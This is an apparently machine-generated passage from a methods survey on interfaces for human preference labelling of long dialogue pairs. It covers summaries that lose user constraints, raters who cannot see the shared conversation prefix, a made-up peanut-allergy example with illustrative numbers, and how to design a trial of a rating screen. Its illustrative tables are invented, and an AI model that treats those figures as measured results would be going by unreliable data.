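| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 91.1% | 80.7% | 96.4% |

The customer-service conversations average about 270 tokens (word pieces, about four for every three English words), and the meetings about 10,000. GPT-5 improved most on the long ones. It still omitted nearly one key fact in five overall, and the two models' summaries were about equally faithful.

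Even when 96% of facts are faithful, many summaries can contain an error, because each summary contains many facts. Zhou and colleagues extracted about 1.1 million facts from 50,400 summaries, or about 22 per summary. If each fact had a 3.6% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 55% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported fact. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would lower this share.

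In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations with an AI assistant. The conversations were 4 to 20 turns long and came from Anthropic's published data, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries. Annotators found at least one invented or distorted statement in 70.3% of the summaries. In 29.7%, the summary left out at least one whole turn, most often from the middle of the conversation.

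Some of these errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, would mislead a rater about the quality of an assistant. In many of the conversations, the user asks for something, the assistant asks a clarifying question, and the user gives details. The summary often put those details into the user's first request, before the assistant's question, which makes a sensible question look like a failure to read. In the study-room pair, for example, the summary might report that the tenant wanted shelves for a room of two metres by three, and that the assistant then asked how big the room was.

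A summary can also present a speaker's claim as fact. If an assistant writes that it is looking up a recipe, the summary may report that it looked one up, although it may never have done so. About a fifth of the summaries contained such errors, which matter when raters are judging honesty.

Summaries also lose tone. Raters in Siro and colleagues' experiment remarked that the summaries did not convey the user's emotion. A tenant's message "For the third time, I can't drill" might become "confirmed that drilling is not possible", and a rater deciding which assistant handled an annoyed user better would then miss the annoyance.

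Small constraints are especially easy to lose. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction, in which software replaces an AI agent's earlier messages with a summary when they become too long for the model to process. They collected 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions and had a model check which ones survived the next summary. Overall, 81% did, but the losses varied by type:

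| Type of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

A ban on drilling resembles the last type. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing the limits. In a separate experiment, they explicitly asked the summarising model to include constraints that should persist, but the summaries still left out rules against cheating. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

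Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses. They placed instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long histories, and the summarisers they tested kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or some 75,000 words, far more than a rater would normally face. At 10,000 tokens, or about fifty turns of 150 words, the summarisers kept around 90% in one of the three settings tested. Most summarisers were also more likely to lose an instruction in the opening turns, where users often explain their situation, than one near the end.

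Both experiments test summaries that models write so that an agent can continue working. A model summarizing for a rater can be given different instructions, and no one appears to have measured how many constraints its summaries would keep.

### Quoting, linking and sharing

The simplest way to preserve constraints is to quote them in a separate list beside the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message separately and add any constraint it found to such a list. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone contained between 1% and 12%, depending on the setting. Telling the summariser to look for constraints helped less, and in ordinary chats it still kept fewer than 40%.

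The list should use the user's own words. In a study by Siro and colleagues, raters judging relevance agreed more when they saw the user's request verbatim (kappa 0.75) than when they saw GPT-4's statement of the same need (kappa 0.51).

Constraints can also change. The method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues adds constraints to the list but has no step for removing them. If the landlord later agreed to drilling, the list would still include the ban. IterChat's annotators can change or remove an earlier preference. For a rating screen, a safer option is to show both the ban and the later permission with their turn numbers, so that the rater can see which came last.

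If each sentence of the summary links to the numbered turns it describes, the rater can click to check the order, the tone or the exact words. Software can also use the links to find some omissions without a model, because a turn to which no sentence links is probably missing from the summary. The links do not reveal a sentence that changes the meaning of its source, and models are poor at finding these. When Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to detect different kinds of error, its balanced accuracy was 83% for missed turns but only 55% for changed meanings (guessing scores 50%).

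Links to the original turns work only if those turns stay available. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes the same argument for AI agents. If an agent may later have to recall any one of many coin tosses, a summary will sooner or later leave out the toss it needs, but a searchable record of every toss will not. However, when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that agents could open, the agents scored no higher than with a summary alone. Perhaps they did not need the missing details, or perhaps they did not know when to look for them, which is also a problem for raters who see a folded history.

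Software should also write every summary from the original turns. If it instead updates the previous summary after each round, anything lost from one summary will be missing from all later ones. In the experiment with the rules against cheating, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93.

For dialogue pairs, the software should write a single summary of the shared prefix and show it once, above both tails. If it summarises each conversation separately, the two summaries of the same opening can differ. Suppose each summary has a 36.8% chance of losing the ban on drilling, the rate that Salle and colleagues found for instructions about what to leave alone. If the losses are independent, the ban appears in only one of the two summaries in 2 × 0.368 × 0.632 = 47% of pairs. The rater would then hold only one assistant to the ban, although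 both had received the same message. A single summary either keeps the ban for both assistants or omits it for both, and including a quoted list of constraints makes the omission less likely.

The model that summarises the earlier turns should not see the diverging turns, because it might then stress details that make one conversation look better. Raters should see the diverging turns in full, because with a summary they would partly be judging the summariser's writing instead of the assistants' replies.

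The screen in *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025) has a similar arrangement. The dialogue history, a topic summary and the current context appear on the left, and the dialogues that different models generated from them appear in random order on the right. Two annotators judged each item, with a kappa of 0.70. This is little evidence of how well the layout works, because the researchers had a day's work relabeled whenever agreement fell below 0.6, and they tested no other screen.

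## What raters miss about consistency when context is hidden

When two conversations share a prefix, raters judge consistency by how well each conversation's later turns fit it. That fit can differ between the two, whereas the quality of the prefix is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison.

### What cancels and what stays

Let h be the history that two conversations share, t a tail, and V the value of the whole conversation:

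V(h, t) = f(h) + g(t) + c(h, t)

Here f(h) is the value of the history by itself, and g(t) is what the tail would be worth after a history that has no bearing on it. The last term, c(h, t), is whatever the actual history adds to the tail's value or takes away from it, such as the cost of breaking an earlier promise. Any value fits this formula, because c takes up whatever f and g leave over. For two tails a and b, the gap is

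V(h, a) − V(h, b) = g(a) − g(b) + c(h, a) − c(h, b)

The history's own value cancels out when the conversations are compared, so no number of comparisons could recover it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that preferences determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant shift.

The c terms cancel only when the history affects both tails equally, for example because both ignore the same request. Otherwise, hiding the prefix reverses the correct choice when the difference between the c terms favours the tail that looks worse on its own and is larger than the gap between g(a) and g(b). Measuring how often this happens in real pairs requires a dedicated trial.

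Pitis and colleagues also model how raters judge answers when they can't see the context. In their model, which covers single prompts, an annotator infers what the user probably wants, and an answer's value is its average across the possibilities. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They suspect that many or even most preference questions ask for judgments that don't hold under all circumstances, which the economist Amartya Sen called "non-basic". They also had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some other context, so a rater who couldn't see the context could only guess.

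Their remedy is to spend some of the annotation budget on writing down the missing context. In a long conversation, the user has often already supplied that context, but raters can't see it if the interface hides the prefix.

### A peanut allergy on four screens

In an invented example, an assistant on a recipe site opens the conversation, and in turn 2 the user says they are planning a barbecue for six and are allergic to peanuts. The next few turns cover the budget, the grill and the drinks. In turn 8 the user asks for a main course, and the two conversations diverge at turn 9. In conversation A, the assistant suggests chicken satay, with a marinade, grilling times and a peanut sauce to make the day before. In conversation B, it suggests lemon chicken skewers in two plain sentences. In both, the user asks what to serve with the dish without commenting on the ingredients, and the assistant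 suggests a salad.

Suppose the satay tail scores 1 point higher than the lemon chicken tail on its own, but its peanuts lower its score by 4 points if the user is allergic. For a rater who knows about the allergy, the gap is 1 − 4 = −3, and by the Bradley–Terry formula that rater picks the satay only 5% of the time. A rater who sees only the tails may assume that one user in fifty is allergic to peanuts. The gap is then 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.92, and the rater picks the satay 72% of the time. That choice is reasonable given what the rater sees, because more than a quarter of users would have to be allergic before the lemon chicken became the better guess.

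| Screen | What raters know of the allergy | Share choosing the satay |
|---|---|---|
| Tails only | Nothing | 72% |
| Summary that omits the allergy | Nothing, though they have read about the budget, grill and drinks | 73% |
| Folded history, opened by half of the raters | Half have read turn 2 | 38% |
| Full text, turn 2 noticed by everyone | All of it | 5% |
| Full text, turn 2 overlooked by one rater in five | Four in five know | 18% |

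The faulty summary is hardly worse than no history in this calculation, but it removes the rater's reason for doubt. A rater who sees only the tails knows that something is missing, while one who reads a summary expects it to mention any allergy and assumes there is none if it doesn't. With the folded history, about a third of raters have to open it for the majority label to be correct.

Hiring more raters doesn't help. If three people see only the tails and the majority decides, they choose the satay reply 80% of the time instead of 72%. Agreement doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the satay reply had a larger lead of 3 points, and the peanuts took 6 points off. Two raters would then agree about 90% of the time whether they saw only the tails or the full text, even though the two screens would produce opposite labels.

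*Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a user with a peanut allergy plans a trip to Thailand. The three baseline methods for handling the conversation's history failed in all 30 runs, and the failed replies drifted toward generic street-food tips. To pass, a reply had to mention the allergy and treat it seriously, so a failed reply didn't always recommend something dangerous. One baseline kept only the recent messages word for word, so it could succeed only while the allergy was still among them. A rating screen that opens only the last few turns has the same weakness, so the rater can miss the same fact the assistant lost.

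### Where the evidence of an error lies

A rater can see an inconsistency only if the screen shows all the text that conflicts. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) defined separate labels for several such errors. Their raters read conversations of about 30 turns and marked whether each chatbot turn contradicted the bot's own earlier words, contradicted or misremembered the user's, repeated information needlessly, or ignored what the user had just said. Raters can judge only the last of these from the preceding message alone. For the others, it matters whether the earlier words come before or after the point where the two conversations diverge.

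An inconsistency can fall entirely within one conversation's tail, the turns after the split. If the satay recipe in turn 9 serves six and the salad in turn 11 serves four, raters can see the mismatch on any screen that shows complete tails, but not on one that stops at the first differing turn.

The allergy falls between the tail and the prefix, and it is an easy case because the user states it outright. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) includes a harder one. In turn 2 a user mentions that there is cat hair all over the couch, then chats about skincare, television and yoga for forty-odd turns. Lilies, which are poisonous to cats, come up in the final turn. A rule that looks for constraints would not flag the remark about cat hair, and a summary would probably leave it out. Even a rater who reads the full text could miss the problem without knowing that lilies, tulips and hyacinths are all dangerous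 to cats.

Sometimes the user repeats an earlier constraint in the tail, which gives the evidence to a rater who sees only the tails. If the user in the satay conversation had asked in turn 10 whether the sauce was safe for someone with a peanut allergy, the tails would have been enough to judge consistency. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) deliberately avoids such repeats in its test conversations. The user sets a constraint early on, and none of the distracting turns that follow restates it word for word, because a repeated rule would only test whether the model can follow a recent instruction.

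Some inconsistencies appear only across the whole conversation, where no single turn is wrong. Burdisso and colleagues call one version of this "procedural hallucination", in which every reply is fluent and plausible but the agent skips steps, repeats them or pursues the wrong goal. In their example, a man wants to book an apartment viewing and gives his name. The faulty agent announces that the viewing is booked without having asked which apartment he wants to see. A rater who sees only the announcement can't tell whether he chose an apartment earlier. His startled reply reveals the fault, but users don't always protest. *InterMT* describes a similar problem, with replies that scored well one by one but drifted in style and left out key steps over a long exchange.

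Such faults are less obvious when they start late. Burdisso and colleagues asked volunteers, before telling them how the conversations had been made, to rate from 0 to 100 how well each one followed the proper procedure. For the three kinds of fault that break the procedure, conversations averaged 14 when the fault began at the earliest of four positions and 58 when it began at the latest. Faultless conversations averaged 94. Part of the rise occurs because a late fault leaves more correct turns in place. Hiding the prefix saves the most reading when pairs split late, but even people who read everything found late faults milder.

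The aids differ in how much of this evidence they preserve:

| Aid | Inside one tail | Between tail and prefix | Across the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix printed once, differences marked | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tails only | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Flags, with the prefix visible | Kept | Kept, and easy to find if the flag is right | Kept, but there may be no single turn to flag |
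| Folded history | Kept | Kept for raters who open it | Kept for raters who open and read all of it |
| Summary | Kept | Kept if the fact survives | Order and repetition mostly lost |
| Summary with quoted constraints | Kept | Constraints kept, passing remarks often lost | Order and repetition mostly lost |

"Kept" means only that a rater could find the evidence. Whether raters do find it depends on how carefully they read.

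### Choosing between translations without the rest of the article

There is no trial with pairs of long conversations, so the nearest evidence comes from translation. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news. The translators judged some of the material as single sentences in random order and some as whole articles of about eight sentences.

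When raters could see the Chinese text and judged which translation conveyed it better, they preferred the machine translation for 50% of single sentences but only 37% of whole articles. They preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin only for whole articles. When they saw only the English and judged which translation read better, they preferred the machine translation for 32% of sentences and 22% of articles.

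The machine translation's weaknesses were inconsistencies between sentences. In one six-sentence article it used three different names for the same app, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator used one name throughout. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives the example of a festival whose name changes between the first sentence and the second. A rater who sees only the second sentence has no good reason to mark it down, especially without the Chinese source.

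These results support showing the context, with two qualifications. Läubli and colleagues had no independent reference answers, so the shift toward the professional translation is an improvement only if that translation was better, as they assumed. Each translation also had its own hidden earlier sentences, which contained some of the errors, whereas the two conversations in a dialogue pair have identical openings. The experiment therefore shows that raters miss contradictions between a passage and its hidden context, but not how often a shared opening would lead to such contradictions.

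### Judging actions without the record behind them

A more recent project comes closer to a hidden prefix, because both options in each pair depend on the same unseen material. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf. Before writing, the agent looks things up in the user's mail, calendar or files, so it may leak something private or leave out something the recipient needs. The 599 annotators read a short story, the user's instruction and two candidate messages, but did not see the agent's 3 to 14 lookups or the 5 to 10 facts it remembered about the user.

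| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Does this message leak private information? | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Does this message omit something relevant? | 75.8% | 0.120 |

The annotators agreed on omissions almost as often as on leaks, but kappa is far lower for omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute this mostly to the base rate. Annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so they would agree 72% of the time by chance, and kappa is about 0.12. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.52 if they had marked half of the messages.

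But the base rate explains only why kappa is low for that level of raw agreement, not why people who marked an omission so rarely agreed on where it was. The same figures imply that when one annotator marked a message as omitting something, a second marked it only about 27% of the time. Missing context is a plausible reason, since an annotator can't tell that a message leaves out a delivery date without knowing that the agent had found one. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that annotators had to infer omissions largely from what the other message contained.

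The annotators' majority labels did better than the low kappa suggests. On 30 pairs that the researchers had carefully labelled, the majority agreed with the researchers' omission labels at a kappa of 0.39 and with their leak labels at 0.62. Both figures come from only 60 messages. No group of annotators saw the full record, so the project can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the hidden material.

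The preference labels look unharmed, with a kappa of 0.606. The cancellation argument predicts part of this agreement, because a fact that both messages leave out counts equally against both. But agreement would also be high if annotators shared a preference for a message whose flaw only the record could reveal. The annotators also had help, because the interface in this commit-first procedure listed which items appeared in each message after they had answered.

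### Reply by reply or conversation by conversation

If consistency depends on the whole conversation, comparing whole conversations should be the better way to find it. Smith, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, with mixed results. One method worked like Anthropic's screen, with a choice between two models' replies in every round. The other was the side-by-side comparison of finished conversations from *ACUTE-EVAL*. Each conversation had six messages per speaker. The researchers had a model they expected to win, and measured how often raters chose it when asked whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation:

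| How the expected winner differs from its rival | Reply by reply, share of choices | Reply by reply, share of conversations won | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes longer replies | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Is 30 times larger | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| Has had extra training on dialogue | 82% | 93% | 70% |

The two reply-by-reply columns leave out the bot's first reply, which is usually a greeting. The whole-conversation method did better when the difference emerged gradually, such as a habit of writing longer replies, or was subtle, such as the difference between the larger and smaller models. It did much worse on the third comparison, where one bot had been trained only on Reddit posts and its replies often made little sense as answers to what the user had just said.

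Those replies had a bad c(h, t). The people who noticed this most reliably were taking part in the conversation and remembered its history. People who read the finished conversations noticed it less, even though they had every message on the screen. Smith and colleagues suggest this explanation for the difference but did not test it separately. Their readers also compared two conversations that had diverged from the start, so the study did not test the effect of hiding a prefix. Even so, the result suggests that reading the history does not give raters the same grasp of it as taking part.

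Finch and colleagues left turn-by-turn comparisons out of their study for a related reason. A fair comparison of two replies requires identical histories, and separate conversations between people and bots have different histories. Dialogue pairs with a shared prefix have the same history up to the point where they diverge.

In another method Smith and colleagues tried, workers rated each reply from a single bot and then the whole conversation. Ratings of later replies tended to predict the overall rating better than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that raters gave more weight to what they had read last. Raters who read a full transcript may therefore remember the satay recipe in turn 9 better than the allergy in turn 2.

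### More context, more time, and mixed agreement

Showing everything also takes time. The largest set of figures on this comes from the yearly WMT conference on machine translation, whose organisers changed their rating screen between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, raters saw one segment at a time (usually a sentence), scored it from 0 to 100, and could not go back. After the last segment, they saw the whole document on a separate page and gave it an overall score. In 2020, raters saw the whole document on one scrolling page, with the source on the left and the translation on the right. They scored each segment and then the document, and could change earlier scores. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) compared the two campaigns, each with more than 1,200 rater accounts, in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*.

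| | 2019 screen | 2020 screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 200 segments | 1 h 6 min | 1 h 51 min |
| Kappa, document scores | 0.280 | 0.333 |
| Kappa, average of the segment scores | 0.433 | 0.390 |

Raters took 68% longer when they could see the whole document. The increase was 37% for documents with fewer than 10 segments and 74% for those with more than 20, so raters apparently used the context. They could revise their segment scores but changed only 1.9% of them.

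These kappas count two scores as matching if they differ by at most 15 points. With the full view, the raw share of matching document scores rose from about 49% to 52%, while the share of matching segment averages fell from about 60% to 56%. A preference label is a judgment of a whole conversation, so the rise in document agreement matters more for dialogue pairs, but it is small.

The change in agreement also depends on the measure. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, can account for how far apart two scores are, not only whether they match. When it does, agreement on document scores fell from 0.340 to 0.282 for the four languages that both campaigns covered. More raters came within 15 points of one another in 2020, but those who did not may have been further apart.

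Grundkiewicz and colleagues say that this was not a controlled comparison. The campaigns used different texts and translation systems, and raters were not randomly assigned to screens. A harder set of documents could have changed any of these figures. The extra time is the firmest result because it is large and grows with document length, as expected if raters were reading.

Their explanation for the falling segment agreement is directly relevant to hidden context. Raters who can't see the evidence of an error tend to give a high score, so they agree with one another. The 2019 raters may have agreed more because they had less information. Agreement was similarly ambiguous when Siro and colleagues cut the history of movie conversations, rising on one of their two questions and falling on the other.

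### When the full transcript makes raters worse

Some people who have worked with long texts would argue for showing raters less, because a rater with too much to read gets tired, skims, and may be less reliable than one who reads a short passage properly. In the calculation for the satay pair, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 18% if one rater in five overlooks turn 2, which is more likely with a long transcript.

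Grundkiewicz and colleagues found signs of such overload on the 2019 document page, which did not align the source with the translation. The time raters spent scoring a document stopped increasing with its length beyond about 20 segments. The researchers think the large block of text may have led raters to give safe, similar scores.

In *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, Castilho (2021) had five professional translators rate translations sentence by sentence and also give each full text one score. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all), they rated the single-sentence task 3.2 on average and the full-text task 1.8. They also found errors harder to spot in full texts. In *Do online Machine Translation Systems Care for Context?*, Castilho, Mallon and colleagues (2023) summarize this line of work, reporting that raters agreed very little when they gave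 one score to a complete document and agreed well when they scored random single sentences. Castilho and colleagues nevertheless advise against random sentences, because raters misjudge quality that way.

Conversations show a similar drop in agreement. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors teach safely, reports lower kappa for longer conversations than for single exchanges in all three subjects and at all three stages of checking, by 0.05 on average. Among crowd raters judging mathematics, kappa was 0.73 for single exchanges and 0.67 for conversations. A likely reason is that raters disagreed about when a problem began, and about whether an early turn was a teaching step or already part of the harm. However, the single exchanges and the conversations were different items, so the conversations may have been harder to judge.

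For the very long conversations in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), annotators were told to read the first 25 turns, 25 in the middle, 25 near the end and some random turns in between, because reading each conversation in full was impractical. That may be enough to judge whether a conversation flows well. But in a conversation of 1,000 turns, the three fixed blocks would cover only 7.5% of the turns, and a rater would probably miss a remark about cat hair in turn 300. Much of the history is effectively hidden from such a rater, even though the full text is on screen.

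These findings are stronger evidence against asking for one verdict on a long text than against showing context. In the second phase of her project, Castilho had eight translators score one sentence at a time, either from random sentences or with the full text available. They found the full-text version less tiring (4.62 against 3.75 on the same scale) and were more confident in their scores with it. Agreement on which of two translations was better fell slightly in one set of texts, from 0.401 to 0.363, and rose slightly in the other, from 0.384 to 0.428.

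An equivalent interface for a dialogue pair would print the shared prefix once, ask whether each assistant turn in the tails fits what came before, and then ask which conversation is better. In the satay pair, the rater would return to the earlier turns to answer the question about turn 9 while they still remembered the recipe. This would take longer than making a single choice, and nobody appears to have tried it on preference labels.

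## Testing whether an interface aid improves labels

Teams that test one of these aids on their own data rarely have reference answers, so they may judge it by how often raters agree, which can lead them to choose the worse interface.

### Higher agreement, lower accuracy

A test could use 100 dialogue pairs, 20 of them context-dependent. The better conversation would appear on the left in half of the context-dependent pairs and half of the others. One group of raters would see only the diverging turns, and another would see the full conversations. These figures are illustrative.

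| | Tails only | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 ordinary pairs | 95% | 85% |
| Right on the 20 context-dependent pairs | 10% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Agreement between two raters | 88.8% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 80% | 92% |

Raters who see only the tails get 76 ordinary pairs and 2 context-dependent pairs right, for a total of 78. Raters who see the full conversations get 68 ordinary pairs and 15 context-dependent pairs right, for a total of 83.

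If raters make mistakes independently, two tails-only raters are both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the ordinary pairs and 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.820 of the context-dependent ones. Their agreement over all 100 pairs is therefore 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.820 = 0.888. For the other group, agreement is 0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.721. Each rater picks the left side half of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5.

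Raters using the tails-only screen agree more often on both kinds of pair, so that screen scores higher on agreement however many pairs are context-dependent. If all 100 pairs were context-dependent, its raters would agree on 82% of them and be right on 10%. The screen scores higher on accuracy only when fewer than about 13% of pairs are context-dependent. Majority voting widens the gap between the screens from 5 points to 12, because it removes scattered mistakes and keeps shared ones. Siro and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own data, that raters had sometimes agreed on the wrong label.

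For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. Several interviewees said that high agreement among raters doesn't make labels correct, but they still pursued it because they felt outsiders wouldn't accept their data without it.

Harvey and colleagues also distinguish five sources of bad labels. Raters can make errors, the instructions can be ambiguous, the question can be subjective, or the raters can be the wrong people for the job. The fifth source is impossibility, where the material lacks the information the label depends on. Hiding the shared prefix makes every context-dependent pair impossible, and more training can't fix that. Impossible items often cause low agreement, so a manager can notice the problem. In the example, the tails-only raters agree because they all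 make the same assumption about the missing context, so the manager can't detect the problem from agreement.

Speed can have a similar effect. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

Two interfaces can also produce similar agreement but different labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 items from Anthropic's data in two formats, once by scoring each reply separately and once by choosing between the two replies. Kappa for the preferred reply was 0.38 in one format and 0.40 in the other, but the raters strongly disagreed about different items in each. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.11 expected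 for unrelated sets of that size. Nobody repeated a format, so some of the difference may come from people judging differently on another day.

### Assigning raters to screens

A trial needs a baseline that keeps all the evidence, most naturally the shared prefix printed once above the two tails. The team can compare this baseline with tails only, a folded history, a summary or flags. Software should randomly assign each rater to one screen, and every group should label the same pairs. Gooding and colleagues changed the task and the documents along with the screen, so their drop in agreement is hard to explain.

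Shi and colleagues had each participant use both DxHF and the ordinary screen. This design cancels out differences between people, but an aid can change how someone works after it is removed. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) reports this effect. Raters who had used AI assistance in earlier studies found more problems without it than raters who had never used it, though fewer than raters who were using it. In a trial of prefix hiding, a rater who has just noticed an allergy mentioned in an opening turn may distrust a screen that hides the opening turns. Giving each rater only one of the screens avoids this but requires more raters.

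Raters in all arms should get the same amount of practice, because they are slow on a new screen at first. Hourly pay should also be equal across arms. With a fixed payment per pair, raters on the screen that takes longest would earn the least per hour and have the strongest reason to skim.

### Fixing the reference answers

The reference labels should be set before the trial by people who will not take part in it. They should read both conversations in each pair in full, without any aid, and agree on which is better. Using the majority choice of ordinary raters is cheaper, but the result then depends on which interface those raters used. If the majority of three tails-only raters set the reference in the example above, the tails-only arm would appear 93% accurate and the full-text arm 73%.

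An AI's comments can also influence the reference scores. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. One researcher, who had read the AI's comments, set the reference scores. Against these, the experts' average error fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale with the AI's help. Against references built only from the unaided scores, it fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Those references favour the unaided round because they include the same experts' scores, so the true gain could lie between the two estimates.

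Careful readers sometimes still disagree about a pair of conversations after explaining their reasons to each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among experts on mental-health safety to their professional frameworks rather than carelessness. Pairs that stay in dispute this way have no single right answer, so the team should leave them out of the accuracy figures. It should also report how many it left out, because the task would otherwise look easier than it is.

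### Planting inconsistencies in known places

Natural pairs may contain few contradictions, and nobody knows in advance where they are. Planting contradictions solves both problems. Similarly, for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had people insert bugs into programs so that researchers could count how many a reviewer caught.

For dialogue pairs, the place of the evidence matters most. A trial could mix four kinds of pair, here with the barbecue conversation as the example:

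| Kind of pair | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix against tail | The user mentions the peanut allergy in turn 2, and one assistant suggests satay in turn 9 | Whether raters find evidence that some screens hide |
| Within a tail | The user first mentions the allergy in turn 10 of both conversations, and one assistant suggests a peanut dressing in turn 11 | Whether a shorter screen makes raters read the tails better |
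| Permitted change | The user asks for vegetarian food in turn 2 and drops the request in turn 6, and one assistant suggests chicken | Whether raters punish a change that the user asked for |
| No planted fault | Two ordinary continuations | Ordinary preference labels |

If tails-only raters do better than the others on the second kind and worse on the first, the trial has separated the benefit of less reading from the harm of missing evidence. The third kind stops raters from scoring well by marking down every change. Similarly, *SKG-Eval* (2026), an automatic method for judging conversations, needs a filter to avoid counting revisions the user requested as contradictions.

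The assistant can also contradict what it said earlier. In an example from *MultiChallenge* (2025), a model tells a user to register a new e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. Several turns later, the user asks whether choosing a book is all that remains, and most models agree. A rater who sees only the last exchange would miss the contradiction.

The easiest way to plant a fault is to copy a good conversation and change one sentence, but this makes the fault too easy to find, especially on a screen that marks differences. Tang and colleagues avoided this in RankJudge by generating the two conversations separately from the same source. In both, the user gives the assistant an opportunity to commit the fault, but the assistant does so in only one. The faulty turn has to match the others in tone and length. A trial of prefix hiding could generate the turns after the point of divergence in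 the same way.

Planted pairs also need human checking. Automatic checks rejected 379 of the 1,200 pairs that Tang and colleagues generated. The researchers read 120 of the remaining pairs and still found 17 with a wrong or doubtful label.

If the aid is a set of flags, the team should include some false ones. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators translations that already contained another rater's error marks, and added marks on words that no earlier rater had faulted. The translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 25% in English–German ones, though the researchers had expected almost none. One English–German rater kept 79%, while the median rater for that pair kept 13.5%, so the average mostly reflects a few people who trusted the marks too much.

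### What to measure, and what each measure can hide

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, separately for each kind of pair | Right choices made for the wrong reason |
| Agreement | Mistakes that all raters share |
| Time per pair | Whether raters read faster or read less |
| Share of raters who open folded turns | Whether they read what they opened |
| Revisions after machine notes | Faults that raters noticed without changing their answer |
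| Share of choices for the left side | Opposite habits that cancel out |

Asking raters to name the turn that decided their choice separates real detections from lucky guesses, so the team can count how many planted faults they noticed. The question should come after the choice, because raters who know they will have to name a turn may start searching for faults. Later pairs would still be affected, since raters would by then expect the question, but this would happen in every arm.

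Separate accuracy figures also let a team estimate overall accuracy on its own data. If a is accuracy on ordinary pairs, c is accuracy on context-dependent pairs and s is the share of context-dependent pairs, overall accuracy is (1 − s)a + sc. The trial's share is artificial because context-dependent pairs were planted, so the team should estimate s by reading a random sample of its real pairs in full. With 200 pairs and a true share near 13%, the estimate would usually fall within about five percentage points of the true share.

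Dong and colleagues changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling the experts, who rated how far they agreed with each score. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, but they revised their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound score. Counting only revisions would have understated how often the experts noticed the errors.

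Agreement between the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 (Krippendorff's alpha) where the AI's scores were unaltered. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the tool helps experts judge more consistently. But shared comments, like shared highlights, can raise agreement even when the comments are wrong. Practice could also explain part of the rise, since no group scored the videos a second time without the AI.

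Because raters may prefer one side, a trial should show each pair in both orders, to different raters. Order can affect individual judgments even when the average preference for one side is near zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models as judges, found only a modest average lean toward the first reply, but the judges kept the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. Among human raters, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the first reply won 43% of choices and the second 37%. The same raters had also given the first replies higher scores when judging them one at a time, so the difference probably came from quality and not position. A trial can check for a side preference by comparing accuracy when the better conversation is on the left with accuracy when it is on the right.

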